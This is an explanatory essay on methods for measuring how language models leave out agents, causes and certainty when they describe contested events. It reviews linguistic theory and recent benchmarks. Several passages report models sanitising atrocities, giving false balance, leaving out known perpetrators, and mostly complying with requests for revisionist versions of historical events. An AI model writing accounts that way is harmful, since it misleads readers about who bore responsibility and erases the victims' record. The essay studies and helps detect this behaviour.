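# Measuring When Language Models Leave Out Who Did What, and Why, in Accounts of Contested Events

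## What is measured, and where the idea comes from

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about wars, massacres, police killings and political disputes. An answer can contain no false statements and still not tell the reader who acted, what caused what, or how firmly this has been established. Linguists have looked for such omissions in newspapers since the 1970s, and researchers now count them in text that models write. The omissions matter most for contested events, which are political or historical events that organised parties describe in conflicting ways, whether or not the evidence settles what happened.

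### One event in four sentences

Suppose soldiers set fire to a village. A reporter has at least four ways to put it:

- an active clause with a named agent: "The army burned the village."
- an agentless passive, which is a passive clause with no "by" phrase: "The village was burned."
- a nominalization, which is a noun made from a verb or adjective: "The destruction of the village caused an outcry."
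- a clause with an event or a thing as its subject: "Fire swept through the village."

None of the four is false, but only the active clause that names the army identifies the agent, meaning the person, group or institution that performs an act. "Fire swept through the village" is active, so a search for passives would miss it, yet a reader could easily take it for a report of an accident.

Agent deletion means mentioning an act without stating its known agent, when readers can't recover the agent from the rest of the text. If nobody knows who burned the village, the passive is accurate and deletes nothing. A passive also deletes nothing if the rest of the text identifies the agent. For example, the history website South African History Online says that eleven demonstrators in Rhodesia "were shot dead", which is an agentless passive, but the sentence continues "when Rhodesian police opened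 fire on a rioting crowd", so readers can tell who fired.

Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had three commercial language models rewrite about 2,000 news articles, once as a summary and once as a short story from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator. One article concerned a man who persuaded his former partner to come to his home "and then allegedly raped her". In the story, the man invites the woman over, they talk, and the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". The story keeps the word "alleged" but no longer says who committed the assault. A reader can guess the agent from the previous sentence, so this is a borderline case of agent deletion under the definition above. Park and colleagues count it because they test whether the doer disappears from that particular action, even if he appears elsewhere in the text. Two researchers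 using these different tests could therefore report different rates for the same texts without either having made a mistake.

Causal flattening means mentioning a cause and its effect but presenting them as mere sequence or co-occurrence. For example, "Families fled because the army burned the village" becomes "The army burned the village. Families fled." Park and colleagues illustrate it with "died from the shelling" turned into "there was shelling, and there were deaths". The label applies only if both events remain in the text. If the text leaves out the shelling, they treat the case as an ordinary omission.

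An account can name who acted and still qualify the claim with a hedge or an attribution. A hedge is wording that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, as in "The army may have burned the village." An attribution names the source of a claim, as in "Survivors said the army burned the village." Neither is a fault in itself. "May have" is right while investigators disagree and misleading once the army has admitted the act. Leaving out a qualifier can also mislead, as when a writer restates what the police said as plain fact. A count of hedges therefore means little until someone has decided what the evidence supports.

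### *Language and Control* and the newspaper comparisons

The idea that such grammatical choices matter politically goes back to the 1979 book *Language and Control*, by Roger Fowler, Bob Hodge, Gunther Kress and Tony Trew. They used the linguist Michael Halliday's grammar, which analyses a clause as representing a process and its participants. Their approach, critical linguistics, later contributed to critical discourse analysis, the study of how language use helps to maintain power and inequality.

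The argument is easiest to see in newspaper headlines. In *The Language of Critical Discourse Analysis*, Billig compares "Police Attack Protestors", "Protestors Attacked" and "Attack on Protestors". A headline writer who uses "attack" as an active verb has to say who attacked. The passive and the noun let the writer leave the attacker out, and the group argued that in such contexts writers do not choose between the forms at random.

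Billig, citing the linguist Ronald Langacker, notes that any English speaker can turn "Police attack protestors" into "An attack on protestors occurred", but no rule of grammar recovers the first sentence from the second. A nominalization can remove the writer's degree of certainty as well as the agent. Fowler's example, from a later book, was the word "allegations". A full clause would have to state who alleged what against whom and carry a tense, and it could show how far the writer believed the charge. The noun can then become the subject of another verb, as when economists write that market forces "dictate" something, which replaces the people buying and selling with an abstraction.

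The idea that grammar can hide responsibility combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a clause leaves out the agent, which anyone can check. The second is that writers leave agents out because it suits them, and testing this requires at least a comparison of writers with different interests. The third is that readers come away unsure whom to blame. This is a claim about readers' minds, and Hart (2013), in *Event-Construal in Press Reports of Violence in Political Protests*, notes that critics have long asked whether a gap in the text becomes a gap in the reader's understanding. Counting missing agents provides direct evidence only about the first claim.

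Van Leeuwen's *The representation of social actors* summarises the better-known of Trew's comparisons, on how *The Times* of London and the *Rhodesian Herald* covered "riots" in 1975 during which police opened fire and killed demonstrators. This was very probably the Rhodesian shooting in the sentence quoted above. Trew found that the papers left the police out of their accounts. He explained this by saying that the papers and their readers had an interest in justifying white rule in Africa, which required accounts in which the regimes' agents promoted "progress, law and order" and never bore responsibility for conflict. Trew found the omission in the text but inferred the motive, and comparing two papers that he thought shared the same interest cannot do much to test that inference.

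His other comparison is more useful to anyone who wants numbers, because he made a table of it. Alioua (1989), in *Analysis of linguistic features in reports of a political event*, sets out the procedure. The material was two reports of the last hours of the 1977 Notting Hill carnival in London, one from the *Sun*, the British daily with the largest circulation, and one from the *Morning Star*, formerly the official paper of the Communist Party. Trew first sorted the terms of each report into processes and participants. He then asked of each clause whether one participant acted on another, which he called a transactive clause, or whether only one participant was involved. Where a clause implied a participant without identifying one, he entered a special symbol, much as a coder today would record a missing party. Finally he put the results in a grid, with those who act down the side and those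 acted upon along the top. The clauses "the youths hit the police", "the police hit the youths" and "the youths ran" would fill it like this, with T for transactive and N for non-transactive:

| Acting | On police | On youths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police | | T |
| Youths | T | N |

The *Sun* report mentioned a participant for every five words, and the *Morning Star* report one for every seven. In the *Sun*, a "rioting mob of black youths" and various gangs carried out many of the actions. The *Morning Star* mentioned the young people in conflict with the police only as "a group of youngsters running down a street", and its headline, which began "Fighting mars end of carnival", had an event as its subject. Police appeared equally often in both papers. They were the most prominent agents in the *Morning Star*, but they acted on people the report did not identify or on their own equipment.

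The left-wing paper left one party to the violence almost invisible, while the *Sun* named more agents. This does not fit well with a simple reading of the 1979 book, which takes missing agents to be a device of the powerful. Naming more agents did not make the *Sun*'s report fairer, since much of that naming presented the youths as the source of the trouble. Trew warned against treating the number of transactive clauses as a measure of an agent's power.

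When Alioua applied an extended version of the method to reports of the 1982 Falklands war in the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Sun*, the contrast largely disappeared. The three papers represented the conflict in similar ways, and all of them used nominalizations frequently. This may be because all three were British papers covering a war that Britain was fighting. But the result is also consistent with part of the pattern coming from the ordinary habits of news writing. A high count of missing agents in one text is weak evidence of a political slant if there is no other text to compare it to.

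### True, complete, fair

A reader can ask whether an account is true, complete, and fair to the parties. Accounts meet some of these standards but fail others more often than one might think.

Whether an account is true depends only on the statements it contains. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice set out the maxims that people in conversation assume each other to follow, and he separated quality (do not say what you believe to be false) from quantity (give as much information as the exchange requires). Alioua similarly remarks that the literal truth of a sentence "is not enough for honesty". Checking claims one at a time against a source tests quality but will normally miss failures of quantity, because leaving out who acted does not contradict the source.

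Park and colleagues measured how often claim-by-claim checking misses these distortions. Leaving aside articles on neutral subjects such as trade and sport, they checked 1,445 of the stories and found 562 that contained nothing at odds with the source article. In 34.0% of those 562, at least one of two model judges still found that the story had removed an agent, weakened the link between a cause and its effect, or confused perpetrator with victim. Both judges agreed on such a finding in only 27 of the stories, a little under 5%. The checking does miss distortions, but the estimate of how many depends heavily on how much one trusts a single judge. Writing a story with a narrator is also a loosely constrained task. The same distortions were rare in the summaries, which are closer to what people want when they ask an assistant what happened.

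Every account leaves out nearly everything, so measuring completeness requires a standard. The usual standard is a reference account, which lists who did what to whom and why, and marks each item as settled or disputed. It is drawn up before scoring. The standard also has to allow for warranted omissions, which are those justified by the task, the length or the state of the evidence. A two-sentence answer, for example, cannot include every commander's name. Measuring omission also requires a judgment about what is correct, at least for the settled items, because otherwise nothing would count as missing. This is a departure from critical linguistics, the tradition the measurement came from. Fowler held that all representation is from some ideological point of view, and critical linguists, as Hart describes their work, were more interested in how versions differed than in which one was correct.

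Judging fairness requires comparing how different sides are treated. An account that leaves out every agent on every side is badly incomplete but may be even-handed. Sometimes a single sentence allows the comparison. Alioua discusses a sentence from a war report in which Israel has fifteen soldiers "killed", by its own count, and the Palestinian side has "lost" roughly 150. Both figures could be right, but "killed" implies a killer and "lost" does not. More often the comparison is between events. Hart reports a study by Lee and Craig of how American newspapers covered strikes in Poland, then Communist, and in South Korea, whose political system was closer to that of the United States. The newspapers blamed the Polish disputes on Communism and the Korean ones on "deviant and violent" protesters. The strikes themselves may have differed, so such comparisons need events that match in the relevant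 respects. They also need rates rather than totals, because if one army carried out nine of ten killings, an accurate account will name it more often.

Coding schemes for agents, causes and hedges measure how complete an account is. They measure fairness only when researchers apply them to matched events or to both parties' acts, and then only in the narrow sense of whether the same kind of omission occurs at the same rate. They do not replace fact-checking, because "The navy burned the village" would score perfectly for naming an agent even if the navy didn't do it.

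### Where models come in

Critical discourse scholars have begun to take an interest in machine-written text. *The rise of large language models* (2024), a conceptual paper in the journal *Critical Discourse Studies*, raises the concern that using language models privileges mainstream language. A model's habits can come from different stages of its training. Developers first train a base model to continue text, using an enormous collection that includes a great deal of journalism. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, the preferences of people or other models between competing answers, and rewards. A habit such as writing that "clashes left twelve dead" could come from the newspapers in the original collection or from raters who preferred answers that sounded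 neutral, and reading the finished assistant's answers will not reveal which.

Models also do much of the scoring. A model judge is a language model that researchers instruct to apply a coding scheme to a text. The judges that Park and colleagues used read the source article and the rewritten version together, decided whether each of six kinds of distortion was present, and quoted the passages they relied on. Because models tend to score their own output leniently, each text went only to judges from the two model families that had not written it. Using model judges makes it possible to score thousands of texts, but it replaces the human reader with another language model that has its own tendencies.

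Whether such scores are useful depends on three questions. Can coding schemes quantify these omissions, given how much the results depend on definitions and on what counts as settled? Do the scores match the judgment of people who read the same texts carefully? Does post-training make an assistant leave out more, or less, than its base model?

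## Choosing the events, the questions and the reference account

"The village was burned" leaves something out only if someone knows who burned it. To score omissions, a researcher therefore needs a reference account of what happened and how firmly the evidence supports it, and the scores can't be more reliable than that account.

Pelevina and Mervaala (2026), in *Whose story wins?*, deliberately used no reference account. They asked three chatbots about climate policy, NATO and colonialism in the Nordic countries and looked at whose perspective dominated each answer. This method suits questions that no archive can settle, such as whether Finland was wrong to join NATO. But they also report that Indigenous perspectives were largely absent from answers about the oil industry, and judging that something is absent requires some idea of what a full answer would contain. Writing that idea down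 beforehand lets other people dispute it.

Researchers have used four kinds of reference: a source text that the model must retell, a baseline written by experts, a factual narrative paired with a revisionist one, and whatever most other models mention. Each detects different omissions and relies on a different authority for what is settled.

### A source text or an expert baseline

A source text is the easiest reference to defend because evaluators don't need to know what really happened. Park and colleagues compared news articles with the stories that models made from them. If the article named the attacker and the story didn't, the model had removed him. This method in effect treats the reporter's account as settled. But if the reporter wrote that "clashes left twelve dead", a faithful summary repeats the omission and scores perfectly. There is also no source text to compare against when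 people ask an assistant about a massacre without supplying an article, as most do.

Expert baselines work for open questions. In *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) used the simplest kind of baseline, a yes or no answer to each question. They studied the Holodomor (the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine), the Holocaust, the Cambodian genocide and the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. For each case, specialists wrote nine questions about claims that deniers make, such as the claim that greedy peasants caused the Holodomor, and agreed on the right answers. The researchers asked five models these questions in English and one other language per case. Of 370 answers, 37 differed from the experts' answers.

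An answer key for yes-or-no questions can be used to detect denial but rarely omission, because the questions name the agents. A model asked whether Stalin knew of the famine has no chance to leave him out. The models also had to justify their answers and could have omitted an agent there, but Ulloa and colleagues examined only the justifications for wrong answers.

Their answer key also shows that specialists can struggle to decide what is settled. One question asks whether the Khmer Rouge, the movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975, committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia. The key gives "No", yet Ulloa and colleagues report in a footnote that the Khmer Rouge tribunal found genocide against the ethnic Vietnamese and the Cham, and they criticise models for neglecting that finding. The "No" may be a mistake, but a model that followed the tribunal would be marked wrong. Another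 question asks whether Tutsi committed genocide against Hutu in eastern Zaire in 1996–97. Llama described atrocities and added that their extent, or their status as genocide, was still under debate. Ulloa and colleagues call these answers "not inaccurate" but count them as errors because the key allows only yes or no.

A one-paragraph reference account can be enough to show that an answer leaves out a name. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had specialists write or check one paragraph on each of 30 topics in 15 countries. A separate group of experts used these paragraphs as a guide and scored the answers of eight free chatbots from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. Using separate scorers prevents people from grading answers by how closely they resemble their own writing.

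The chatbots sounded neutral, with national averages for neutrality between 3.75 and 4.69. Scores for balance, which covers whether answers fairly include the relevant actors, were as low as 3.38 for Peru. The scorers' notes are more useful here than the scores. The scorers found that answers about Egyptian elections varied in how clearly they explained what makes the elections uncompetitive, such as the imprisonment of particular challengers. They also found that answers about West Papua, an Indonesian region with a long conflict over self-determination, often emphasised "long-standing tensions" and didn't fully convey the many allegations against the security forces.

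The overall score is a plain average of the four ratings. An answer with 5 for neutrality and tone and 3 for factuality and balance still averages a respectable 4, and vague wording may well have helped it get the two 5s. Dragomir and colleagues also accept that another panel might rate neutrality or balance differently on subjects such as caste or secularism. To count the known agents an answer left out, the experts would have to turn their paragraph into a list and check the answer against it.

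### What most other models mention

Experts are slow and expensive. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote among models instead. It draws on 156,486 answers in which 14 models, prompted with "Tell me about" and a name, described 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Another model compared each answer with lists of international crimes, human rights and development goals, and recorded, for instance, whether the answer accused the person of a war crime or credited them with fighting corruption. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description mentioned an accusation or a credit, it became part of the reference. Noels and colleagues call leaving it out "soft censorship", without claiming that anybody intended the omission.

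In English, the models agreed to this extent on at least one crime for 310 figures born in developed countries outside the United States. GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9% of them.

The method needs no historian and scales to thousands of people, but the threshold limits what it can find. If all 14 models give usable answers, at least 12 have to mention a crime before leaving it out counts as an omission. The method therefore misses any omission shared by three or more models. That is a serious gap, since developers train their models on much of the same text, and the models may share omissions as a result. The panel was also mostly Western, which Noels and colleagues say may inflate the omission rates of the other models. The models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, too few to separate censorship from ordinary disagreement.

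Another problem is that the analysis didn't control for answer length. Claude, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to have the highest omission rates, and they also wrote the shortest answers, averaging between about 1,010 and 1,160 tokens (words or pieces of words). No other model averaged below 1,680, and DeepSeek averaged almost 2,900. Short answers leave out more of everything, so the results can't show whether the three models with the shortest answers avoid accusations or are just brief.

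Refusals also affect the omission rates, because a model that refuses to discuss someone gives no answer to check for omissions. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left things out of its answers, while DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when the figure was Chinese. A table of omissions alone would make the models that refuse seem to withhold less information than they do.

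### HistoricalMisinfo: two narratives for each event

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) presents HistoricalMisinfo, a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. Each event has two short narratives, one that follows mainstream scholarship and one that gives a documented distortion promoted by a government or an ideological movement. For the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, the factual narrative describes how a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals, and how the disaster stayed hidden. In the revisionist narrative, Soviet officials say nothing or call it a small industrial accident.

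A revisionist narrative, unlike an expert baseline, lets researchers check whether the facts missing from an answer are the ones an interested party wants left out. Comparing answers with two narratives is less suited to events that have three or more competing accounts, or on which scholars disagree, because every answer has to fall nearer to one narrative or the other.

For each event, the language model Gemma-3-27B wrote one request for each of 11 scenarios, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five medium-sized models responded to the 5,500 requests. Three model judges compared each response with both narratives and decided by majority vote whether it was closer to the factual one. In a second run, the requests explicitly pushed for the revisionist narrative. The table gives the percentage of responses that the majority judged non-factual.

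| Model | Neutral request | Request for the revisionist version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6 | 96.9 |

The right-hand column mostly measures whether models follow instructions. The results for neutral requests better indicate what an ordinary user would get, though none of these five models is among the leading assistants of late 2026.

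The judges also graded each non-factual response. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of these responses, depending on the model, presented the revisionist version as true. Another 71.5% to 86.3% fell into two milder categories, sanitisation and false balance. A sanitised response mentions the event but removes or softens its worst facts. A falsely balanced one treats the two versions as equally valid. The remaining responses included the core facts but were somewhat vague or had small errors.

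These percentages are shares of each model's failures. Sanitisation made up 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and 44.3% of Mistral's, but Mistral failed almost three times as often, so roughly 14% of all its responses were sanitised, against 6% of GPT-4.1-mini's. Ortu and colleagues call sanitisation the dominant failure across all the models, but this is not true of Grok-3-mini in their own figures. False balance accounted for 44.7% of its failures, and the two categories together never exceed 86.3%, so sanitisation can account for at most 41.6%.

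HistoricalMisinfo's sanitisation rate covers euphemisms, such as "hardships" for a famine, as well as agentless wording, such as "deaths occurred", so it is not a rate of agent deletion. The judges' instructions require a response to implicate the perpetrator of a state crime, but for the main yes-or-no decision, judges are also told to forgive missing mechanisms as long as the response admits the bad outcome. HistoricalMisinfo therefore catches some missing agents but, by design, misses much causal flattening. For example, a response could pass if it said that a government presided over a famine but omitted how its policies caused the deaths.

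The absolute rates depend on the judge. GPT-4.1-mini failed on 8.3% of neutral requests according to the Qwen judge and on 28.2% according to the Gemma judge. All three judges put Grok-3-mini first and Mistral last, but they disagreed about the order in between. The majority verdict mostly matched that of human raters on a small sample, but a difference of two or three points between models still means little.

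Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most non-factual responses. Fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters produced the fewest. Length explains only part of this. A post had 280 characters and a museum label about 80 words, while a textbook chapter had at least 700 words, so some of the omissions in the short formats were probably warranted. But the speeches ran to 350 words or more and were still among the worst. The data record had fields for key figures and casualties, and an empty field is harder to overlook than a missing clause. The debate scenario asked for arguments on both sides, so some of what the judges marked as false balance was what the user had requested.

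Other failures may come from how Gemma wrote the requests. Ortu and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a museum label about "a significant industrial accident" in the Soviet Union in 1957. The model that answered invented a burst dam that killed hundreds of people. It should not have made up an event, but the request never mentioned Kyshtym, radiation or an explosion. Some requests may also have supplied the facts whose omission the judges were meant to detect, because Gemma was given the factual summary and told to reflect the historical consensus.

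The authors curated all 500 pairs from scholarly and archival sources, without professional historians. They acknowledge that their view of what belongs to the core of an event affects every score. They also write that they don't treat the narratives as definitive ground truth, yet their instructions to the judges label the factual narrative "GROUND TRUTH". A historian might have caught some slips. One of the five printed examples is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual narrative gives 1968 as the year the revolution began.

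### Building a reference account

A reference account can borrow from all of these. Besides marking each item as settled or disputed, it should give the reason. For the burned village, with invented facts, it might begin like this:

| Who | Did what | Because of what | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unidentified gunmen | Ambushed an army patrol | Unknown | Act settled, agent unknown |
| Soldiers | Burned the village | The ambush | Act and agent settled, because the army admitted both; motive disputed |
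| The regional commander | Ordered the burning | The ambush | Disputed: an inquiry says so, the commander denies it |
| The residents | Fled | The fire | Settled: both parties' records agree |

Each item must be split this finely because the parties to a conflict often agree on one part of an event and dispute another. They may all accept that soldiers burned the village but disagree about who gave the order. If the whole event were labeled "disputed", an answer could leave out the soldiers without penalty.

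The hardest decision is what counts as settled, and the researchers should write down a rule for this before anyone sees a model's answers. A sensible rule might accept an admission by the party responsible, a finding by a court that heard both sides, or agreement between inquiries run by people with different sympathies. A bare denial by an interested party shouldn't be enough to make an item disputed, because any government could then improve its score by issuing a statement. The absence of an official finding doesn't prove that something never happened, which is close to how the key of Ulloa and colleagues handled eastern Zaire.

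Anyone who applies the rule will have a standpoint. Ortu and colleagues note that most of their material came from English-language or Western academic sources, and a panel from another scholarly tradition might sort some items differently. Two people who know the different parties' accounts can draft the list separately, then publish their disagreements along with the final version. Researchers can also rescore the answers with the most arguable items switched from settled to disputed, to see whether the ranking of the models depends on those historical judgments.

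When an item is disputed, a good answer gives the competing claims and says who makes them. An answer that names the commander as if this were settled omits the dispute, so it is at fault even though it names an agent. The reference account should give ranges for numbers. Ulloa and colleagues marked Gemini wrong for saying, based on a published figure of 78,000, that an estimate of 80,000 deaths at the Majdanek camp was somewhat too high. The account also needs a date, because a new inquiry can settle an item after developers have finished training a model.

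Finally, the researchers need a way to decide which omissions an answer's length limit justifies. They could ask several specialists, who haven't seen the list or the models' answers, to answer the same question within the same limit. Items that most of the specialists include are fair to expect from a model. This keeps the useful part of the 80% rule, its reliance on what informed writers consider worth saying, but uses the judgment of people who know the subject.

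### Matched events and events without a known agent

Suppose a model leaves out the agent in 40% of its answers about killings by one army and 10% of its answers about killings by another. The difference could come from bias, or from the first army's killings being older, less well documented or harder to attribute. A matched design compares events that differ in who was responsible but are similar in the kind of act, the number of victims, the period and the strength of the evidence. Killings by opposing sides in the same war are often good candidates because they share a period and much of their press coverage.

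HistoricalMisinfo can't support such comparisons. Seven countries supply 84.2% of its events, while the United States and the United Kingdom supply two events each. The non-factual rate was 38.4% for Guinea and 11.4% for Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that the rate is lower for well-documented events with international consensus, that heavily contested events may attract published rebuttals, and that scarce documentation in English may raise the rate. The Guinean and German events differ in several of these ways, so the data can't separate the explanations.

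Exact matching is possible if the model works from a supplied text. A researcher can write one report of an attack, change only the name of the army, and ask for a summary of each version. Any consistent difference must come from the name. But this tests only how a model retells an attack, which may differ from how it recalls one.

Some of the events should have agents that nobody has identified, so that the correct answer leaves the agent out or says that it is unknown. Without these events, a model that has learned to always blame somebody would get a perfect score for naming agents. They also test the coding, since a coder or model judge who reports agent deletion in these correct answers is reacting to the grammar and ignoring the evidence.

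Asking questions in several languages can reveal differences that asking only in English would miss. *Same question, different history* (2026) covers 75,896 answers from 11 models about disputes over who deserves credit. Only 4.6% of the answers left out every rival and presented one claimant's credit as settled fact, but the language of the question changed which claimant the model put forward.

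A model's weak command of a language can look like political distortion. Ulloa and colleagues counted 20 errors in 100 answers about Cambodia, 18 of them in the 55 Khmer answers and two in the 45 English ones. One model, Mixtral, sometimes replied in Khmer with irrelevant phrases such as "Angkor Wat". They present the case as evidence that models do worse on less documented atrocities, but weak Khmer could also explain many of the errors. A few simple, nonpolitical factual questions in each language would show which models can use it well enough to be tested.

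Translation can also change a question's meaning. When Pelevina and Mervaala used the Finnish term for climate obstructionism, ChatGPT and DeepSeek interpreted the question as being about people who obstruct climate change. In Khmer, Ulloa and colleagues asked two of their questions twice, once with the standard word for "Vietnamese" and once with a common derogatory one, which at least lets readers see the effect of the word.

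### Wording the question and collecting the answers

The wording of a question can determine which agents the answer names. When Pelevina and Mervaala asked which companies bore the greatest responsibility for climate obstructionism, the chatbots criticised oil and forestry firms. When they asked about "the responsibility of the Finnish forest industry", the chatbots largely repeated the industry's account of its own sustainability. "Responsibility" can mean blame or good conduct, and the chatbots used whichever sense the question suggested. Answers to questions about how NATO's growing presence "undermines" or "improves" the security of Indigenous peoples also mostly followed the question's premise.

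The grammar of a question may also affect the answer. In *Contextual StereoSet*, a study of stereotypes rather than history, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had models predict whether the witness to a minor crime would turn to the police, family or a neighbour. Changing "someone broke into a car" to "a car was broken into" shifted how often GPT-3.5 chose the police by 13.2 percentage points. This was an exploratory result with one old model, and neither sentence identifies the thief. Still, it would be careless to ask "Who killed" about one side's killings and "How did people die" about the other's.

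A neutral question should neither name the agent nor steer the answer away from it. "What happened in" followed by a place and a date usually works. The place and date have to be specific enough to identify the event, or the model may write about a different event or invent one, as in the museum label. Words such as "clashes", "riot" and "massacre" suggest how blame is divided, so the question should avoid them where possible. If an event is known only by a loaded name, the researcher can ask with and without the name and report both results. Filling in one fixed template for every event is also safer than letting a model that has seen the reference account write each question.

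After the neutral question, the researcher can ask directly, in a fresh conversation, who carried out the act. If only the second answer names the army, the model had the information but left it out of the first. If neither answer names the army, the model lacks the information, which calls for a different remedy. Pelevina and Mervaala saw something similar. Indigenous perspectives were absent from answers about NATO in general but appeared when the question mentioned Indigenous peoples.

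Every model should get the same word limit, and the researchers should check that each answer keeps to it. Asking for answers at two or three lengths is better still, because an agent who is missing at 50 words but present at 300 was probably left out for lack of space. The analysis should also include the actual length of each answer, as *Same question, different history* does. That paper measures length in tokens, but token counts can't be compared across languages because the software that splits text into tokens treats each script differently.

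Models also give different answers to the same question, so one answer per question isn't enough. If a model deletes the agent in 30% of its answers to a question, there is a 70% chance that a single answer won't show the deletion, but less than a 3% chance that none of ten answers will. Ulloa and colleagues repeated their questions after four months and got the same yes-or-no answer in 96.2% of cases, but free text can vary far more than a yes or no. Even in their study, eight of the 37 original errors had become correct and six correct answers had become errors. Six of the eight corrections were Mixtral's answers in Khmer, so the model may have changed in the meantime.

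Collecting more answers per event doesn't make up for having too few events. Iran has the highest non-factual rate in HistoricalMisinfo, 52.7%, but that figure comes from 55 responses about a single event. Anything unusual about that event or the narratives written for it could affect all 55. *Same question, different history* accounts for this by treating answers about the same dispute as related when it estimates uncertainty. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore usually collect a modest number of answers per question and spend the rest of the budget on more events.

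## Coding who acted

A coder compares each answer with the reference account, act by act. If the account lists soldiers burning the village, the coder must decide whether the answer mentions the burning and whether a reader could tell from the answer who was responsible. Two schemes from linguistics help with this. Michael Halliday's analysis of transitivity sorts clauses by the kind of process they describe and the roles they give to the participants. Theo van Leeuwen's social actor categories cover the ways a writer can leave people out or refer to them.

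### Halliday's process types

School grammar calls a verb transitive if it takes an object. Halliday used "transitivity" more broadly, for the whole arrangement of process and participants in a clause. He distinguished six types of process:

| Process | Example | Main roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | The army burned the village. | Actor (the army), Goal (the village) |
| Mental | The residents feared the army. | Senser (the residents), Phenomenon (the army) |
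| Verbal | The commander denied the charge. | Sayer (the commander) |
| Behavioural | The survivors wept. | Behaver (the survivors) |
| Relational | The village was a ruin. | Carrier (the village), Attribute (a ruin) |
| Existential | There was a massacre. | Existent (a massacre) |

When a writer describes a killing or an arrest as an action, the clause expresses a material process. "There was a massacre" is an existential clause, which has no grammatical role for the killer.

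Comparing the roles each party gets can reveal a pattern that no single clause shows. Van Leeuwen analyses a 1990 *Sydney Morning Herald* feature article about immigration. It opens with "80 young white thugs" attacking African street vendors in Florence, so the thugs are Actors in a material process. Australians who oppose immigration are mostly Sensers, who are "bewildered" or feel "besieged" by immigration. The article therefore shows racists abroad acting while Australian opponents of immigration mostly have feelings, and the word "besieged" casts immigrants as attackers.

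Researchers can also count roles across many texts. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) counted them in 366 titles and abstracts of research on generative AI in universities. AI was the most frequently named actor, with 2,050 mentions, and most of the verbs that followed it were verbs of action. Students appeared more often with verbs of knowing, judging and verifying. No sentence explicitly described AI as responsible for anything. The method was rough, since the software linked an actor to a verb if it came within the next six words, and Poudyal cautions that frequencies establish patterns but not motives.

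A participant's grammatical role can also be the opposite of their role in the event. Van Leeuwen's example is a sentence in which people of Asian descent "received a sudden cold-shoulder from neighbours and co-workers". They are the subject of an active verb, but the neighbours and co-workers did the shunning. A program that counted subjects would attribute the shunning to its victims. In "our intake of migrants", only the word "our" indicates an agent. Van Leeuwen therefore starts from what people did to each other and then looks for all the wordings that can express it. A coder who works from a reference account does the same, because they have a list of acts before they look at the grammar.

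### Van Leeuwen's social actor categories

Van Leeuwen separates three degrees of leaving somebody out. In suppression, the text mentions an act but never refers to the person who did it, so a reader who asks "but who did the killing?" finds no answer. In backgrounding, the text doesn't mention the person alongside the act but does elsewhere, and readers can infer the connection "with reasonable (though never total) certainty". Radical exclusion removes both the person and the act, so an analyst can find it only by comparing several accounts. When van Leeuwen compared texts about starting school, fathers were entirely missing from those written for teachers, although many children's stories included them.

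Agent deletion is the suppression of an agent whom the reference account identifies. Passives and nominalizations are the familiar ways to do it, but van Leeuwen lists several others:

- An infinitive can stand as the subject, as in "To maintain this policy is hard", which doesn't tell readers who maintains it.
- An adjective can contain a judgment without a judge. "Legitimate fears" leaves out who decided that the fears were legitimate.
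- Some verbs let an object seem to act by itself. In "The door of the playhouse opened and the teacher looked in", the teacher probably opened the door, but it might have been the wind.

When a writer does include the agent, they can identify it more or less precisely. The next table illustrates some of van Leeuwen's categories with examples about the village, except for the last example, which is van Leeuwen's own.

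| Way of referring | Van Leeuwen's term | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal name | Nomination | Colonel Sarr burned the village. |
| Group or institution | Collectivisation | The army burned the village. |
| Number | Aggregation | Some forty soldiers burned the village. |
| Place | Spatialisation | The capital took revenge on the village. |
| Unspecified person | Indetermination | Someone set fire to the village. |
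| Instrument | Instrumentalisation | A 120 mm mortar shell slammed into Sarajevo's marketplace. |

The mortar shell example shows why a reference account needs a date. The sentence very probably describes the shelling of February 1994, and United Nations investigators could not at first establish which side had fired. In 2003, a war crimes tribunal attributed the shell to Bosnian Serb forces. Wording that doesn't say who fired was therefore defensible in 1994 but now omits a known agent.

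### Five questions for each act

A coder can combine the two schemes into a short list of questions and ask them in the same order about every act in the reference account.

1. **Does the answer mention the act?** A verb, a noun or a direct result is enough. "Twelve villagers died" counts as mentioning a killing, because otherwise the vaguest wordings would drop out of the score. The coder should mark such cases as "result only", so that others can recalculate the score without them.
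2. **Does the answer state the agent together with the act?** The agent may be the subject, but it may also follow "by" or "from", or appear as a possessive, as in "the army's destruction of the village".
3. **If not, can a reader recover the agent from the rest of the answer?** The coder has to quote the passage that identifies the agent and may not use outside knowledge. If the passage fits two parties equally well, the agent isn't recoverable. It also helps to note whether the passage is in the same sentence, the next one or further away.
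4. **How specific is the reference?** Three levels are usually enough: as specific as the reference account, less specific but still pointing to the right party, and too vague to tell the parties apart. "Soldiers" identifies the army if only one army was in the area. If two armies were fighting there, it identifies nobody, and the coder should treat the agent as missing.
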